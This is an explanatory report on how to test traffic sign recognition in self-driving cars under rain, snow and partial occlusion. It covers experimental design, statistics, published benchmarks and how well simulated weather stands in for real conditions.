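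Rain is harder to scale down because drop size determines how drops fall and bend light. A stationary car also gets wet differently from a moving one. At 72 km/h, a car meets the rain at 20 metres per second, about three times the speed at which a 2 mm drop falls. More water hits the windscreen, and the airflow pushes it across the glass instead of letting it run down. Passing a chamber test shows that the camera and software can read a sign through the chamber's rain when the car is stationary. It provides little evidence of how they perform with spray, motion blur or a wiper at speed.

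On a closed track, engineers can test sign recognition from a moving car. They can fix a branch 2 m in front of a sign, drive past at a set speed, then remove the branch and repeat the drive. They can also cover the bottom fifth of the sign with white sheeting to imitate snow, or move the same sheeting to the left half of the first digit. These drives test the detector, the tracker and the voting between frames, and the engineers know exactly what the sign shows.

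Engineers on a test track don't control the sun or the wind, so the light may change between two runs and a branch placed in front of a sign may move. The track may also be missing from the car's map, in which case a system that combines camera and map data won't behave as it would on a public road.

Track tests are limited mainly by the number of runs. If a car reads a covered sign correctly on all 20 passes, its true failure rate could still be 14%, because a car with that rate would complete 20 passes without an error about one time in 20. A perfect score therefore rules out little beyond frequent failure with that branch on that sign. ISO 21448 mentions simulation, track tests and long-term vehicle testing together. Engineers usually combine them by searching for failures with the cheaper methods, then reproducing the worst ones with a real car.

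### What the standards accept as evidence

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 to systems that learn from data. It covers how to choose and check datasets, how to test the trained model both alone and as part of a larger system, and how virtual testing relates to physical testing. It leaves hazard analysis to ISO 21448 and related standards.

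Under the document, each project must build its own argument that its system is safe enough, because there is no simple pass mark for a sign classifier. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. A carmaker that relies on drawn rain would have to justify using it as a substitute for real rain, and explain why it believes its list of triggering conditions is long enough. ISO already lists the 2024 edition as due for revision.

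## How should an experiment isolate the condition that causes a failure?

Video recorded from a car in the rain is poor evidence of how rain affects sign recognition, because other conditions change too. Clouds darken the scene, so the camera may lengthen its exposure and blur the sign. Other vehicles throw up spray, and the wipers cross the picture. Drivers slow down, which gives the software more frames of each sign. If the car misreads more signs on a wet day, the raindrops, darkness, spray or wipers could be responsible, and the slower driving may have prevented further errors.

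Confounding occurs when a second factor changes along with the one under study and also affects the result, so the data can't show how much each contributed.

Comparing miss rates across weather conditions can mislead if the type of road also varies. In the Qualcomm recordings, Lazar and colleagues' system missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. They attribute the lower rate in snow to slower driving, but the type of road could produce the same pattern, since the system missed 0.32% of signs in towns and 1.16% on highways. Suppose half of the signs filmed in clear weather were in towns and half on highways, but nine in ten of those filmed in heavy snow were in towns. The expected miss rates would be 0.74% in clear weather and 0.40% in snow, even if snow made no difference on either kind of road.

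The Edge-TSR videos have the same weakness. According to Mishra and colleagues, signs appear in 71% of the frames of the city video, 21% of the rain video and 13% of the video from dark country roads. The system processed 38 frames a second in the rain video, compared with 32 in the city video, because it had fewer signs to classify. The two videos therefore differ in how often signs appear and how fast the software runs, as well as in the weather.

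Engineers can reduce confounding by comparing wet and dry drives only when the road type and speed match. This works for recorded factors, but the effect of an unnoticed smear on the windscreen can't be separated from the effect of the rain. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), a study of driving software that reacts to hazards, describes the same problem in driving logs, where the hazard, the car's motion, the road layout and the driver's behaviour all vary together. The study therefore used a simulator to add or remove a hazard while keeping everything else the same. It did not use the simulator to estimate how often cars crash, which needs different data.

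### One experiment with the same signs

A controlled experiment on signs could use one camera, 1,000 signs and these settings:

| What changes | Settings |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, light, heavy |
| Share of the sign covered | 0%, 25%, 50% |
| Edge from which the cover extends | left, right, bottom |
| Distance | 100 m, 50 m, 25 m |

Cover of two sizes from each of three edges gives six conditions, and an uncovered sign makes a seventh. Combining these with three levels of rain and three distances gives 63 versions of each sign, or 63,000 pictures in all. This is a factorial design, which means that it includes every combination of settings. Any of the tools described earlier, from drawn rain to a test track, could produce the pictures.

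Existing tests cover parts of this plan. CURE-TSR changes one condition at a time but doesn't include signs partly hidden by a branch. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) also used it to test classifiers in rain and snow. Noe and colleagues varied how much of the sign was covered and where, but not the weather. Gimaletdinova and colleagues left rain, fog, snow and poor light to future work.

Engineers testing the effect of rain first have to decide whether to include the camera's response to it. If they fix the camera's exposure, they measure the effect of the drops alone. If they leave it on automatic, they also measure how the camera adjusts to a darker scene. An engineer repairing a classifier may want to isolate the drops, but a carmaker estimating the classifier's performance on wet roads needs to include the camera's adjustment. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) recommends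 varying causes, such as lighting and exposure, instead of effects, such as blur and noise. The usual corruption tests add blur and noise separately, but a long exposure in dim light can produce both.

On a track, the order of the runs matters too. If engineers do all the dry runs in the morning and all the wet ones in the afternoon, the position of the sun changes along with the rain. Alternating wet and dry runs, or shuffling them, prevents this.

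Some of the 63 versions, such as an 80 sign with its left half covered, can't be read. The experiment should therefore record three results (right, wrong and no answer) and count no answer as correct for these versions.

### Comparing each sign with itself

Because the same signs appear in every condition, engineers can compare each sign with itself. Suppose they photograph 1,000 signs at 50 m, first dry and then in heavy rain, and get these invented results:

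| | Read correctly in rain | Not read correctly in rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Read correctly when dry** | 900 | 60 |
| **Not read correctly when dry** | 10 | 30 |

Accuracy falls from 96% to 91%. Only the 70 signs whose results changed between conditions provide evidence of whether rain helps or harms recognition, because the other 930 had the same result in both.

McNemar's test asks how surprising their split would be if rain made no difference. Each changed sign would then be as likely to go one way as the other, like a tossed coin, and about 35 would go each way. With *b* for the signs read only when dry and *c* for those read only in rain, the test calculates

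$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-10)^2}{70} \approx 35.7$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 one time in 20, and a value of 35.7 or more about twice in a billion. Rain almost certainly reduced accuracy in this experiment. The loss was probably between 3.4 and 6.6 points (95% confidence interval).

The same loss in a smaller test is much weaker evidence. If 6 of 100 signs were readable only when dry and 1 only in rain, the net loss would again be 5 points, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance one time in eight.

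Pairing also saves work. If engineers used different signs in each condition, they would need nearly 1,800 signs per condition to measure the loss just as precisely. They would also have to make sure that both groups contained equal numbers of signs that are hard to read in any weather.

### When two conditions act together

In an invented example, a classifier reads 99% of signs correctly with neither rain nor a branch, 95% in rain, 80% behind a branch and 60% with both. Rain alone lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and the branch alone lowers it by 19, so accuracy with both would be 76% if the effects added. The measured accuracy is 16 points lower than that. This is an interaction, meaning that the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones.

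Another common method uses odds, the number of right readings for each wrong one. The odds are 99 with neither condition, 19 in rain and 4 behind the branch. If each condition divides the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the odds with both are

$$\frac{19 \times 4}{99} \approx 0.77, \qquad \text{and the accuracy is} \quad \frac{0.77}{1 + 0.77} \approx 43\%$$

This is the same as adding the changes in the logarithm of the odds, known as log-odds. Measured against this prediction, 60% is better than expected. Two further methods are also in use:

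| Assumption about separate effects | Predicted accuracy with both | The measured 60% is |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in percentage points add up | 76% | worse |
| Each condition spares a fixed share of the correct readings | 77% | worse |
| Each condition divides the odds by a fixed factor | 43% | better |
| Each condition multiplies the error rate (by 5 and by 20) | 0% | better |

"Worse than the sum of its parts" therefore means little unless the researcher names the scale. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test two treatments or study two causes of a disease, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives separate formulas for the first three scales. If both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational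 data*. The reporting guide *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* notes that neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism. By the same reasoning, the 60% figure can't show whether drops and leaves disturb the same part of a network.

For road safety, percentage points are the most useful scale because they translate directly into the number of signs misread. In this example, the system misreads 16 more signs per 100 than we would expect from the separate tests. Researchers should still publish all four accuracies so readers can make the other comparisons.

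The four figures also show why it can be hard to divide the blame for a failure between rain and the branch. Adding rain to the clear picture lowers the score by 4 points, but removing rain from the picture with both conditions raises it by 20. For the branch, the changes are 19 and 35 points. The total loss is 39 points in either order, but rain accounts for 4 of them if it is added first and 20 if it is added second.

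In an extreme case, testing conditions one at a time can miss both causes of a failure. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) examined software that uses camera images to control robots. Either altered lighting or an altered camera view could be enough to make a task fail. Correcting the lighting alone lowered the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, correcting the view alone lowered it by 0.19, and correcting both lowered it by 0.86. On a road, snow over a sign's number and mud on the lens could each prevent a correct reading. An engineer who cleaned only the lens would see no improvement and might conclude that the mud was harmless.

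Combined conditions can also do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested AI models that use several kinds of input, and damaged more than one kind at once. Depending on the combination, the joint loss averaged between 0.94 and 22.62 percentage points less than the sum of the separate losses. The strongest single kind of damage accounted for most of the effect. The same should sometimes happen with traffic signs, because a branch can't make a sign harder to recognize if fog already hides it completely.

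### What tests of weather and cover have found

The fullest published test of how weather and occlusion together affect traffic sign recognition appears to come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching one stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They varied cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height across three levels each, and combined these with four arrangements of objects around the sign, for 972 scenarios. They kept the speed, road and driving behaviour the same throughout.

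Five detectors processed each frame. An approach counted as safe if their average confidence in the stop sign reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m away, its stopping distance on a dry road, and did not drop below 0.75 afterwards. With a clear view in good weather, the average confidence reached 0.75 in time. The table shows four approaches in which a parked ambulance hid part of the sign.

| Weather and light | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
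|---|---|
| Clear, day | about 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain, night | about 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain and some cloud, day | 11 to 12 m |
| Thick cloud, moderate rain and fog, night | 11 to 12 m |

In all four cases, recognition came far too late, mostly because of the ambulance. Rain and cloud by day delayed recognition by another 1.5 to 2.5 m, less than a fifth of a second at that speed. In heavy rain at night, confidence also fell from 0.68 to 0.55 as the car got closer, then recovered.

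These approaches cannot be used to calculate an interaction between rain and occlusion, because none of the paper's case studies combines heavy rain with an uncovered sign. The daytime rain approach also has more cloud than the clear one, so both rain and cloud differ between them. The four arrangements do not form a scale of occlusion either. Two have an ambulance in front of the sign, but another has a fire engine behind the sign, which makes it harder to pick out without covering it.

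Rain also increases the distance at which the car needs to recognise the sign. With a reaction time of one second, the paper's formula gives a stopping distance of 25.8 m on dry asphalt and 50.7 m on wet asphalt with poor grip. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry distance in all weather, so their test understates the danger of late recognition in rain.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. A second set of scenarios changed the colours and texture of the sign. In clear weather, average confidence was about 0.40 at the stopping distance and became reliably high only at about 8 m. In thick fog with a low sun, it was 0.02 at the stopping distance but reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 m. Fog therefore looks very harmful when measured by confidence at the stopping distance, but slightly helpful when measured by the distance at which confidence becomes high. Engineers should choose the measure before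 they see the results.

### Covering many combinations with few tests

Vassilev and colleagues say a basic limitation of their design is that the number of combinations grows rapidly as factors are added. Two more factors with three levels each would have increased the number of scenarios from 972 to 8,748.

One solution is to run the simpler combinations and predict the rest. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) did this in *TestifAI* for five tasks, including German traffic sign classification, where the classifier's accuracy on unchanged images was 97.6%. Three kinds of image change, each either absent or at one of five strengths, give 216 combinations: the unchanged image, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three. Their tool runs the 91 with at most two changes, and a second model learns from the results to predict the other 125.

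If the changes act independently, a classifier that keeps 90% accuracy under one change and 80% under another should keep 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, under both. Comparing such products with the measured results for pairs of changes shows whether they do act independently. If they don't, the second model can still learn the pattern from the results for pairs.

Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running every combination. The overall error was below 7%, but it reached 10.9 percentage points in one task for the group in which all three changes were strong. Predictions that far off can't replace a real test of the worst conditions. The sign test combined darkening, video coding errors and blur, and later overexposure, so it doesn't show how rain or branches affect recognition.

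Another solution is a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of any two settings at least once. For example, three levels each of rain, cover, distance and light make 81 combinations, but nine tests contain every pair:

| Test | Rain | Cover | Distance | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% | 100 m | day |
| 2 | none | 25% | 50 m | dusk |
| 3 | none | 50% | 25 m | night |
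| 4 | light | 0% | 50 m | night |
| 5 | light | 25% | 25 m | day |
| 6 | light | 50% | 100 m | dusk |
| 7 | heavy | 0% | 25 m | dusk |
| 8 | heavy | 25% | 100 m | night |
| 9 | heavy | 50% | 50 m | day |

The method relies on failures needing only a few conditions at once. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most software failures, and all or nearly all involve no more than six. That evidence comes from conventional programs, in which a particular combination of conditions either triggers a bug or doesn't. The same limit may not apply to a classifier, because its accuracy can decline gradually as conditions get worse.

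A covering array is better for finding failures than for explaining them. Heavy rain on a half-covered sign occurs only in test 9, at 50 m in daylight. If the car fails there, the cause could be the rain, the cover, the distance or some combination. Engineers can then run a full factorial design on just those conditions, which takes far fewer tests than running one on every condition.

### How many signs are enough

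The earlier limit of 14% after 20 faultless passes on a test track comes from a general rule. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still consistent with such a result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 300 signs produces no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 signs without a failure. Each condition needs its own test of this size, because results from dry weather can't be used to estimate the failure rate in heavy rain.

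The rule requires independent trials, and 30 frames of one sign are not 30 independent trials, because a leaf stuck to the sign affects all of them. A common formula estimates how many independent trials a set of frames is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per sign, and ρ measures how similar the results for one sign are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a car films 100 signs for 30 frames each and makes no mistakes. If all 3,000 frames are treated as independent, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%. If ρ is 0.9, the frames are equivalent to about 111 independent trials, and the limit rises to 2.7%. The simplest precaution is to count each approach to a sign as one trial and score the speed limit that the car finally shows.

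Different signs can also share a cause of failure. A car that passes 1,000 signs with the same smear on its lens provides good evidence about that smear but very little about other dirt, so engineers need to test many dirty lenses to learn about their effects in general.

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a single effect, because an interaction is calculated from four uncertain accuracies. In the earlier example, if each accuracy came from a separate group of 100 signs, the 16-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With 1,000 signs per group, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

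### From test results to an error rate on the road

An experiment includes as many pictures of signs in heavy rain as in dry weather, but cars don't encounter the two conditions equally often. The average accuracy over all 63 versions would therefore be a poor estimate of reliability on the road. For a better estimate, engineers multiply the error rate in each condition by the share of signs that cars pass in that condition, then add the results.

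The shares below and the error rates in clear weather and rain are invented. The 36% error rate on partly hidden signs is the YOLO11x network's result in the study by Gimaletdinova and colleagues.

| Condition | Share of signs met | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, sign uncovered | 85% | 1% | 0.85 points |
| Rain, sign uncovered | 12% | 5% | 0.60 points |
| Sign partly covered | 3% | 36% | 1.08 points |
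| **All signs** | 100% | | **2.53%** |

Covered signs are 3% of the total but cause 43% of the errors, so the estimated overall error rate depends heavily on how common they are. If they made up 6% of signs and those in clear conditions made up 82%, the overall error rate would rise to 3.6%. A better count of overgrown signs could improve the estimate more than another thousand tests in clear weather.

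Rare combinations of conditions have little effect on the average error rate. If 12% of signs are in rain, 3% are behind branches, and the two conditions are unrelated, 0.36% of signs have both. The interaction of 16 points in the earlier example would then add 0.06 points to the overall error rate. The interaction would still matter a great deal to someone who drives along a wooded road in a wet climate.

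The shares should count signs, not hours or kilometres, because a car passes fewer signs in an hour when traffic is slow. In the Qualcomm results, for example, weighting the system's miss rates in towns, in the country and on highways by the number of recorded sequences gives 0.64%, but the published total is 0.49%. This is probably because town sequences contain more signs, so the low miss rate in towns counts for more in the total. A driver who mostly uses highways should expect a miss rate closer to the highway figure of 1.16%.

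### Leaving out signs that nobody could read

In August 2026, Lazar and colleagues proposed using their five occlusion levels to exclude hidden signs from benchmarks. Their system also classifies signs as readable, unreadable or seen from behind.

Leaving signs out of the test can make a system look better without changing it. In the example above, removing all covered signs lowers the measured error rate from 2.5% to 1.5%, but the driver still faces an error rate of 2.5%.

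The rule for unreadable signs is riskier than the one for hidden signs. Lazar and colleagues call a sign unreadable if motion blur, severe weathering or partial occlusion has compromised its face. A benchmark that dropped all these signs would miss many failures caused by the conditions it is meant to test. Motion blur, for instance, depends on the camera's exposure, which the manufacturer can change.

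The occlusion labels are also uncertain. The researchers' preferred model separates covered signs from uncovered ones fairly well, finding 92% of the covered ones. But it correctly labels only 36% of the signs in the 75% occlusion level, and only 44% of the signs it assigns to that level belong there. The researchers attribute the difficulty partly to subjective judgements by the people who labelled the training pictures.

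Errors in occlusion labels can hide a sharp drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier reads 80% of half-covered signs and 20% of signs that are three-quarters covered. If only 44% of the signs labelled three-quarters covered really are, and the rest are half covered, the classifier will score 54% on that group, far above its true accuracy of 20% on three-quarters-covered signs. In a controlled experiment, engineers avoid this problem by setting the occlusion level themselves.

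It isn't clear whether Qualcomm's miss rate of 0.49% leaves out hidden signs. The paper presents the occlusion label as a filter for benchmarks, but its results section describes an unfiltered evaluation of all objects up to 200 m.

If a benchmark leaves signs out, people should choose which ones before they see the classifier's answers, and the same list should apply to every system. Otherwise, a system can raise its score by labeling more of its difficult cases as unreadable. The results should also include the number of signs left out and the error rate when those signs are counted.

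## Do simulated rain and pasted-on branches predict failures on real roads?

Controlled experiments mostly use simulated weather, because researchers can't turn real rain on and off while keeping the sign and the light the same. The results apply to real roads only if the simulation affects a classifier the way real weather does. How close the match must be depends on what engineers want to find out.

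### Three standards for a simulation

A team choosing between two classifiers needs only the right ranking of models: the classifier that reads more signs in drawn rain should also read more in real rain. A team deciding whether to work on rain or fog first needs the right ranking of conditions, so the drawn rain and the drawn fog must both have realistic strengths. To state how often a car will misread signs, a team needs the right error rate. This is the strictest standard, because a simulation that gets every error rate right also gets both rankings right. The reverse doesn't hold, as these invented accuracies show:

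| | Drawn rain | Real rain | Drawn fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 92% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Classifier B | 88% | 70% | 80% | 86% |

Classifier A outperforms classifier B in every column, so the simulation ranks the two correctly. But it wrongly shows fog as worse than rain, and it underestimates A's error rate in rain as 8%, when the true rate is 20%.

The largest test of the first standard uses street scenes rather than signs. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models that label every pixel of a picture as road, car, building and so on. They scored each model on pictures with 15 standard computer-made corruptions at severity level 3, and again on ACDC, a collection of real driving pictures taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of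 scores means a perfect linear relation in which both rise together, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Computer-made effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions when comparing models. This holds for the average and for snow, but it is too strong a claim for fog. Scores on simulated frost predicted scores in real fog better than scores on simulated fog did, which suggests that part of the correlation comes from better models doing better in all conditions. The poor result for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

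Even a perfect correlation would not show how high error rates are on real roads. If every model lost 10 points of accuracy in simulated snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would still be 1.

Sielemann and colleagues provide some evidence on the third standard for signs. They designed 43 of their rendered sign types as a "synthetic twin" of GTSRB, with similar camera settings. Even so, their network trained on real photographs had an error rate roughly a hundred times as high on the rendered signs as on real ones. They say that test data must meet considerably higher requirements than training data. Test images have to produce an accurate error rate, whereas training images only have to help a network learn something useful.

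### What drawn rain leaves out

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) simulates rain in a way that is typical of the simpler tools. It removes 60% of the colour, shifts the rest towards blue and darkens the picture. It then adds up to three groups of 100 to 500 short slanted lines, some soft blobs for drops on the windscreen, and blur. Finally, it swaps pixels with others up to 4 pixels away. A swap that leaves a nearby car easy to recognise could scramble the number on a sign 50 m away, because the strokes of a digit at that distance are only about 2 pixels wide in the earlier example.

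Many tools draw the same rain streaks over the whole picture, however far away the objects behind them are. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the depth of the scene and draw streaks in ten layers, with long, sharp ones near the camera and faint ones farther off. They also add mist, puddles and reflections on the wet road, at ten levels of intensity. In a survey of 77 people, 61% of the realism ratings for these pictures were 4 or 5 out of 5. Puddles matter much less for reading signs than for finding the road surface. Drops on the windscreen would matter more for signs, but this method doesn't draw them.

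Exposure is harder to imitate than brightness because darkening a finished picture, or brightening it again afterwards, doesn't reproduce the blur and noise of a real camera in dim light.

Drawing new rain or dirt on every frame makes voting across frames look more accurate than it is. If rain makes a classifier misread 20% of single pictures and the errors are independent, most of five readings will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the errors come from one drop that stays in front of the sign, all five readings may be wrong together, and the error rate stays near 20%.

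### Rendered rain and real rain

Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, set their rain in millimetres per hour. A physics program calculates where each drop larger than 1 mm would be, given the rainfall, the camera and the speed of the car. For each visible drop, the software picks a matching streak from a library of photographed-looking streaks, works out its brightness from the surrounding scene, and blurs it if it is out of focus. Drops too small or distant to fill a pixel become a haze, which lets through this share of the light:

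$$t = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d}$$

*R* is the rainfall in mm/h and *d* the distance, here in kilometres. As with fog, *t* is the share of contrast that remains. A sign 50 m away keeps 96% of its contrast at 5 mm/h, 81% at 50 mm/h and 58% at 200 mm/h. Fog with a visibility of 200 m leaves 47%, so by this formula even a cloudburst reduces a sign's contrast less than moderately thick fog.

The researchers also tested detectors on real rainy footage from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. They kept only pictures whose weather labels matched a historical weather database. These pictures were dark and gloomy, with no visible falling rain. They did show blurred drops on the lens, which the physics program doesn't draw.

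A second version of the software therefore passes each picture through a generative network trained on real footage to reproduce the look of wet scenes, then adds the calculated rain streaks. The table gives the mean average precision of one detector, YOLOv2, before any training on rainy images.

| Kind of rain | Clear | Rain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, rate unknown | 32.5 | 16.3 | 50% |
| Calculated streaks and haze, 200 mm/h | 34.6 | 20.4 | 41% |
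| Learned wet look plus streaks, 100 mm/h | 34.6 | 7.5 | 78% |

Real rain did more harm than a simulated storm of 200 mm/h, a rate that hardly any of the recordings can have reached. With the wet look added, the simulation overestimated the harm. Neither version gives an error rate that an engineer could use, although both correctly show that rain reduces performance. The real figures are also rough. Another table in the paper gives 24.7 and 11.1 for the same test, a loss of 55%, and the rainy pictures come from only 15 scenes, which differ from the clear ones. The test also covers road objects in general, so the losses for signs could be larger or smaller.

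The calculated rain is more useful for showing that the ranking of models can change. ESPNet, one of six models for labelling street scenes, was among the best three in clear weather, but in calculated rain of 200 mm/h it lost 85% of its score and came last. It is unknown whether real rain would reorder the six in the same way, because the researchers tested only one of them on real rain, using 25 labelled pictures.

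How realistic an image looks is a poor guide to its value as a test. When 67 people rated realism from 0 to 1, real rain photographs scored 0.77, images from the generative network alone 0.68, and images with calculated rain 0.44. Yet the network drew the reflection of a pole where there was no pole, and it gives no control over the amount of rain. The snow drawn by Agnihotri and colleagues looked unlike real snow, but tests using it still ranked the models well.

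### Branches with hard edges

The 3 cm twig in the earlier example is 1.2 pixels wide at 50 m. If it lies evenly across two pixels, it covers 60% of each. When the twig's brightness is 40 and that of the white sign face behind it is 200, the camera records both pixels at 104, a soft grey line. A program that draws the twig on the finished picture sets one pixel to 40 and leaves its neighbours at 200. The classifier then receives a much sharper edge than a camera would record, and sharp edges are one cause of its errors. Engineers can avoid this by pasting the twig onto a large, close-up photograph and shrinking the result. They would still have to add the branch's shadow on the sign and show the branch moving across it during the approach.

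The evidence on whether pasted-on cover can stand in for real cover is mixed. Kassaw and colleagues conclude from tests on animals and other objects that artificial cover is an appropriate proxy. But networks that Gimaletdinova and colleagues trained on signs with pasted-on squares and stripes still did poorly on signs behind real obstacles.

The exact look of whatever covers an animal may not matter much as long as some features, such as its head, legs or fur, still show. But two speed limits can differ by a single stroke, which a leaf may hide or imitate. Testing with plain masks can also rank models wrongly. The memory that Zhu and colleagues added to their network didn't help when real objects covered the target, but a team that tested only with grey masks would have kept it.

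### Weather from generative models

Generative models can add cloud, wet roads and lying snow that simple tools can't. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six tools to add fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear driving pictures. Three AI models then judged whether each result looked convincing and kept the content of the scene. They accepted 94.8% of the pictures from the best generative model, Qwen, and 26.3% from the best rule-based tool. The rule-based tools did better on fog, at 62% and 64%. Real photographs of rain scored 93.3% and those of snow 91.7%, so the three models found Qwen's pictures about as convincing as real ones. However, the models often disagreed with each other, and one accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of all the edited ones.

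The two kinds of tool fail in opposite ways. Of the rejected pictures from the best rule-based tool, 97.5% were rejected only for looking unrealistic. For Qwen, two-thirds of the rejections were only for changed content, or about 17 of 480 judgements (3.5%). This may be an undercount, because a judge looking at a whole street could easily miss a changed digit on a small sign. If edits altered even 1% of the signs in a test, they would add as many apparent errors as a good classifier makes on clear signs.

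*Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (Li, Gao and Huang, 2026) reports that general image models distort digits, bend shapes and shift colours when they generate traffic signs. The paper's own model receives a written description of the sign, a flat drawing of it in measured colours, and a second drawing already fitted to its place in the picture. Text-reading software found exactly the right text on 91.1% of the resulting signs, compared with 44.2% for a general model about eight times as large. The model was built to produce more pictures of rare signs, and the study did not involve weather. No published study appears to have compared a classifier's errors on generated wet or snowy signs with its errors on the same signs in real rain or snow.

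The nearest thing to such a comparison concerns day and night. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) took test sets of wildlife and road pictures that lacked night scenes and filled the gap by turning day pictures into night ones. The enlarged tests were better at distinguishing models trained on night pictures from models trained without them, and their results were closer to those from a complete set of real pictures. This is good evidence for the first standard.

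Editing images by written instructions worked very poorly for this purpose, however, so the researchers had to train their generator on real day and night pictures from the same collections. A team without pictures of snow-covered signs couldn't use this method to make them.

### Real weather, but different signs

Real footage avoids the question of whether simulated rain is realistic. In *Learning Region-Based Attention Network for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Zhou, Zhan and Fu (2021) used video of Russian winter roads to build an ice-environment benchmark of 5,806 images containing 43,290 signs. They trained and tested four networks on it, and did the same with GTSRB.

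| Network | German signs, 43 types | Russian winter signs, 9 groups |
|---|---|---|
| PFANet (their own) | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| MicroNet | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| HRNet | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| EfficientNet | 94.1% | 84.0% |

MicroNet fell from second place to last, so results on clear German signs would have been a bad basis for choosing a network for these roads. It is impossible to say how much of the fall is due to ice, because the country, the camera and the sign types also differ, and about two-thirds of the winter signs are no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

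The winter scores are also probably too high. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the video frames before splitting them into training and test sets, so the training set may contain near-copies of test frames. They also merged more than 130 sign types into nine groups, so mistaking one speed limit for another doesn't count as an error.

The Chinese benchmark CCTSDB 2021 can be used to compare kinds of weather within one collection. In *CCTSDB 2021*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2022) took pictures from dashboard videos drivers had posted online, and sorted 1,500 test pictures by weather and light. Detectors had to find each sign and place it in one of three broad groups. The last two columns show the share of signs found by each of two detectors, out of the nine tested.

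| Condition | Pictures | Signs | Signs per picture | YOLOv5 | Libra R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 400 | 579 | 1.4 | 85% | 79% |
| Fog | 40 | 61 | 1.5 | 81% | 72% |
| Snow | 100 | 166 | 1.7 | 81% | 91% |
| Cloud | 300 | 655 | 2.2 | 81% | 59% |
| Night | 500 | 1,279 | 2.6 | 61% | 53% |
| Rain | 160 | 488 | 3.1 | 47% | 48% |

YOLOv5 found barely half as many of the signs in rain as in sunshine, and the share of its detections that were correct fell from 96% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues blame water on the windscreen, which fits the blurred drops in the nuScenes pictures. They say the results for snow were mild because most of it lay on the ground.

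But Libra R-CNN also lost 20 points between sun and cloud, even though clouds don't hide signs, so something else must differ between the groups. The rainy pictures contain twice as many signs per picture as the sunny ones, and a picture with many signs probably includes more small, distant ones. YOLOv5 found 56% of the smallest signs and 88% of the medium-sized ones, so part of the apparent effect of rain may be an effect of distance. Collecting more footage in the same way wouldn't fix this, because the rainy and sunny pictures would still show different signs.

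The same caution applies to *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which scores traffic signs as a separate class and reports significant losses in real rain.

### Using both

Simulation is the only way to vary one condition while holding everything else constant. When Sielemann and colleagues changed only the motion blur on their rendered signs, a network's robustness score fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and then to 0.84. Researchers could not attribute such a small change to blur in a road trial. But only real footage can show whether blur, streaks or drops on the glass were the right effects to simulate.

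It makes sense for engineers to start by watching an hour of wet driving footage. They will see drops on the glass but may see hardly any rain streaks, and can focus on simulating drops if so. They can then simulate each effect separately on clear pictures of real signs, and finally photograph some of the same signs in real rain.

For drops on glass, this last step can be done without rain. *Rainy screens* (2020) describes an earlier collection of 1,119 pairs of pictures with and without drops, and notes that the method works only for scenes that don't move between the two shots. This seriously limits its use for cars and pedestrians, but road signs don't move. An engineer in a parked car can photograph a sign through a clean windscreen, spray the glass and photograph the sign again.

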